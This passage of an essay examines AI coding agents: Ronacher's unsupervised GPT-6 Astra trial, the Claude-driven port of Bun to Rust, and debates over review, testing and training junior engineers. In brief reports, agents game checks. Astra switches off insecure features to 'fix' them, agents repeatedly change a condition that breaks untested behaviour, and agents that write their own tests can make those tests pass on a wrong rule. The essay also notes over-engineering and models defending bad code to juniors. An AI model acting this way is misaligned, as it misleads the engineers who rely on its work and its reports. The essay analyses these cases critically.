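In May 2026 Ronacher and Zechner warned in the Wall Street Journal that companies' current productivity gains came with outages, security holes and code that is expensive to maintain (Mims, 2026, *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming*). Zechner, who supplied the direct quotations, called Claude Code one of the most broken programs he had ever used and blamed its developers' use of AI. Catherine Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, replied that its display flickered because the team was releasing features quickly, and that the team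 had largely fixed the problem.

Ronacher and both AI companies gave people the final responsibility for AI-written code, but how much of it those people had to read was an open question. Rohan Varma, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, told Mims that engineers could use Codex to check its own code, but that OpenAI's engineers were ultimately responsible for reviewing whatever AI had written for critical infrastructure serving millions of people. Wu said that "The human still has the end responsibility", which doesn't require anyone to read the code.

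Ronacher (2026) wrote in *The Coming Loop* that he wanted to read the code so that he could explain under pressure what his system does without first asking an AI. The essay is about loops in which a program outside the agent checks whether a task is finished and, if not, sends the agent back to work. He'd had little success with them for code he cared about. A loop amplifies agents' tendency to add fallbacks, so the program looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. He thought hands-off tools in June 2026 produced worse code than he had gotten the previous autumn, when a person stepped in more often.

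He also worried that if a team could only understand its code with a model's help, it would be stuck when the price rose or trade restrictions cut off access. Still, he expected loops to spread, because attackers would run them against other people's software and defenders would need them to keep up with the large number of reports.

*The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, July 2026) extends the argument to teams. An engineer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions, and the conversation showed both of them whether they still agreed on how it worked. With agents, one engineer can add a login system while another adds caching, without the two having to speak. Each change may be reasonable and nothing fails straight away, so the team gets no warning that nobody understands the whole program.

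Better tests don't answer this argument, because a test can catch a fault without anyone learning how the program works. The rule in "90%" doesn't fully answer it either, because if only one engineer reads every line, that engineer may be the only person on the team who understands the system.

### The Astra trial

Several people had told Ronacher to try a software factory, a setup in which agents plan, write and check code for long periods without a person steering. He ran one over a weekend with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, and described the result on 7 September in *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026).

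He wanted a modified version of CPython, the standard program for running Python code. It had to support virtual threads, which use so few resources that a program can run large numbers of them, and stricter rules about which parts of a program can use a variable. He gave the model one prompt and did not oversee it after that. The model set up its own workflow, kept notes in a folder and started subagents, which are additional agents that each do part of the work.

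Ronacher switched it off after about 35 hours. By then it had made 79 commits and added a net 75,000 lines, and the agents had exchanged around 1,400 messages. He put the usage at about 4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Later in the post he put it at about 1 billion, worth around $1,200 at list prices, without explaining the difference.

He published samples of the code. One C function chose between operations numbered 0 to 72, so a reader who saw operation 43 had to look elsewhere to learn what it did. The function began as a helper for tests, but by the end other code relied on it. In another file, the agents kept functions in a list and called them by position, using number 6 to register a task and number 8 to register a task about to run immediately. If somebody later inserts an item near the start of such a list, calls to every position after it reach the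 wrong function. Some tests lacked normal spacing and indentation, and some C code had several statements on one line, which CPython's developers don't do. The task names in the agents' notes went from 1, 2 and 3 to "8b2c2b3".

Ronacher suspected that the model's training had caused the cramped formatting. Agents write a lot of throwaway code to run commands, and short code saves tokens there. He thought a reward for brevity might also be affecting code that people have to keep. Two of the cramped tests used 10% fewer tokens than the same tests properly formatted. That makes his explanation plausible, but he couldn't see how OpenAI had trained the model.

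He concluded that the factory had produced "absolutely nothing of value" and that he hadn't learned how to run a better one. This was one run on an unusual project, from a single prompt in a style he called stupid, and only he judged the result, mostly on whether the code was readable. He didn't report whether the new interpreter worked, though fragments of the agents' notes in his samples appear to record thousands of passing tests. His shorter experiments with earlier models had usually produced software that was imperfect but "digestible".

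Ronacher met the same faults in ordinary work with Astra, so the long trial was not the only cause. In *It's just a model*, jmduke (2026) agreed with him that the industry was putting in more effort for little extra output, but found that Astra handled his own problems well and failed mainly when it lacked context. The trial shows that agents can pile up unreadable code for a day and a half if nobody stops them, but a single trial can't show how often this happens.

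### Checking without reading

In August 2026 Willison argued that an engineer has to be able to verify a change with confidence, but that reading every line is only one way to do so and has "never been the most effective way to validate a change". His argument has some merit. Ronacher once committed broken code himself, and a reader can easily overlook a timing fault that a test with thousands of simulated clients would expose.

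Willison gave more human attention to code where mistakes could do more harm. In September, after AI models helped find security flaws in Datasette, his open-source data tool, he and Alex Garcia spent almost a week on the fixes. For most flaws, one of them wrote a test that exposed the problem and the other wrote the fix, so two people looked at each of those.

Cherny, in a statement that month which Willison quotes, said that production code written by Claude "should have a higher bar" than code written by a person. He listed Anthropic's safeguards, which include

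- lint rules, which automatically reject forbidden patterns in the code;
- ordinary tests, and tests in which Claude exercises the whole program;
- fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to make it crash;
- automated code reviews, security reviews and refactoring.

He warned that without them, a team can end up with "a mess that is hard to maintain". He and Ronacher therefore agree that careless use of agents can produce such a mess.

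Automatic checks can replace many of the complaints a reviewer would otherwise repeat. Geoffrey Huntley, whom Willison also quotes, wanted agents to use his library for diagnostics, so he wrote a script that rejects any change that bypasses it, with an instruction to the agent to use the library. Such checks catch only faults that somebody has already noticed.

Agents that review other agents' code can find new faults. Cherny said in June that Anthropic used several Claude agents with different perspectives and caught "pretty much every bug" (Fortune, *Claude Code is writing all the code*, 2026). He gave no figures, and a company can't count the bugs that all its reviewers miss. Anthropic's engineers also sometimes found such reviews "myopic", and had to steer Claude away from over-engineering against hypothetical problems. Ronacher had complained about the same tendency in agent-written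 code.

The Claude Code team said in October that for each change, it asks what could go wrong and which check, automated or human, would catch it. Claude reviews most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but somebody has to judge correctly what could go wrong.

### The Bun port

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is the most impressive case for the other side. Anthropic acquired it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because many of its crashes and leaks came from memory mistakes that Rust's compiler can reject or that Rust avoids by cleaning up memory automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that converting the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.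 Agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at list prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, and at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning. These reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong. One found that the new code, which had compiled without errors, released memory that another library was still using. Sumner watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he saw a problem, he had Claude change the process instead of correcting files by hand.

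The final change added just over a million lines, far too many for Sumner to read. He relied heavily on Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it ran about 60,600 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the port once every test passed on all platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

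Sumner later counted 19 new bugs in the Rust version, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that it had removed. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and he reported that "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic, but Willison found convincing signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code in July.

One of the 19 faults shows what the tests could miss. In Zig, code inside an assertion (a check that something is true) runs in every version of the program, but code inside the similar-looking Rust command does not run in the version users receive. One assertion also added a file to a list for live updates. Developers' test versions still added the file, but the released version did not, so some web projects stopped updating properly.

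Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asked why anyone should trust this test suite to check a million unreviewed lines when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but the question is fair. The best answer is that a port is easier to check, because it only has to behave like the old program and agents could compare each file with its original. The agents also copied at least one old error.

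Liu (2026) was more concerned about maintenance. No person had fully read the port's thousands of commits, so an engineer who faces a strange failure may have to fix a system that nobody has ever understood. Sumner had partly prepared for this by making the Rust code follow the Zig code closely, so that his team could still navigate it. The team therefore still knows the design, but not every translated line.

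A port can also fall behind its original. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, looked at Rust rewrites that agents had made of its 185,000 lines of C. In a passage Willison quotes, he said the curl project had fixed about 200 bugs in the three weeks or so this took, and none of the rewrites had those fixes. Bun avoided this problem because its own team adopted the port.

### Does an independent check explain the difference?

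Bun's agents had to pass tests that existed before they started, while Astra's agents wrote new tests alongside new features. Suppose an agent has to allow refunds within 30 calendar days but counts only working days. If it also writes the test, it may count working days there too, and the test will pass, whereas a test written by someone who understood the rule would fail.

Ronacher's own experience fits this explanation. In *The Coming Loop*, about eleven weeks before the Astra post, he named porting as a job where loops work well, and reported that he had successfully ported MiniJinja, his template engine, to Go. He accepted a port from a loop but rejected a new design from a factory, and he put the difference down to the kind of work, since a port transforms code that already exists. He thought the check didn't have to be objective and that another model could sometimes do the judging.

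A user can check an agent's bug fix without reading the code, but that check helps only with what it covers. In *How we built a software factory*, Phillips describes how agents handle bug reports for Astro, a toolkit for building websites. They reproduce the bug, turn it into a failing test and build a trial version with a fix. The system opens a pull request only after the person who reported the bug confirms that the fix works. Open reports fell from over 200 to about 30. In one series of bugs, though, the agents repeatedly changed the same condition, which fixed the reported bug but broke something else that no test covered. They stopped changing it once the maintainers added a comment explaining the condition.

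Other projects have managed without tests written before the agents started work. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which Codex wrote every line over five months, including the tests. The product had daily users inside the company, and engineers still steered the work. Spawn, an online game that Willison wrote about in October, lets agents change the live program every hour. Players' reports and errors reveal many of the faults, and the team can undo a bad change in 30 seconds. When the developers tried Astra for security fixes, Astra secured the insecure features by switching them off. Willison had trouble imagining this style of work where failures are more serious.

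An independent check therefore probably explains part of the gap between Bun and the Astra trial, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to tell how much. Sumner planned the work and watched it, while Ronacher deliberately did neither. The port cost about 16 cents per added line ($165,000 for a million lines) and the factory about 1.6 cents ($1,200 for 75,000), although the models and their prices differed. Sumner judged his result mainly by how the program behaved, while Ronacher judged his by how the code read. A fairer comparison would have the same model do the same port twice, once with the old tests and once without, and have engineers run both programs and read their code.

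Ronacher's email service was new, so he had no older version to compare it with. He could partly check the code against the interface specification he had written himself, but that couldn't show whether a rate limiter would work during a surge in traffic. For code like that, having a knowledgeable person read it was one of the few independent checks he had.

### Engineers who have never written code

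Someone has to recognise a bad design or choose the right test, and the engineers in this dispute learned to do so by writing code for years. A novice who only instructs agents may never learn. Ronacher and Zechner told Mims that companies were shrinking the supply of junior engineers by expecting AI to replace them. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher added that juniors pick up bad practices from agents when nobody guides them, because a model will generate a convincing defence of its bad code if a junior asks about it.

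Wu was more hopeful, telling Mims that AI lets junior engineers take responsibility for a feature from the first idea until customers use it. They might then see the results of their decisions sooner than juniors who spent their first years on small tasks. Learning from results should work well for faults that show up quickly, but it works badly for a missing random delay, which may do no harm until thousands of clients return at once, perhaps after the junior has changed jobs.

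Novices could also write some programs by hand for practice, as children learn arithmetic before they rely on calculators. Employers used to get useful code from that practice but mostly wouldn't now, so somebody would have to pay for it as training.
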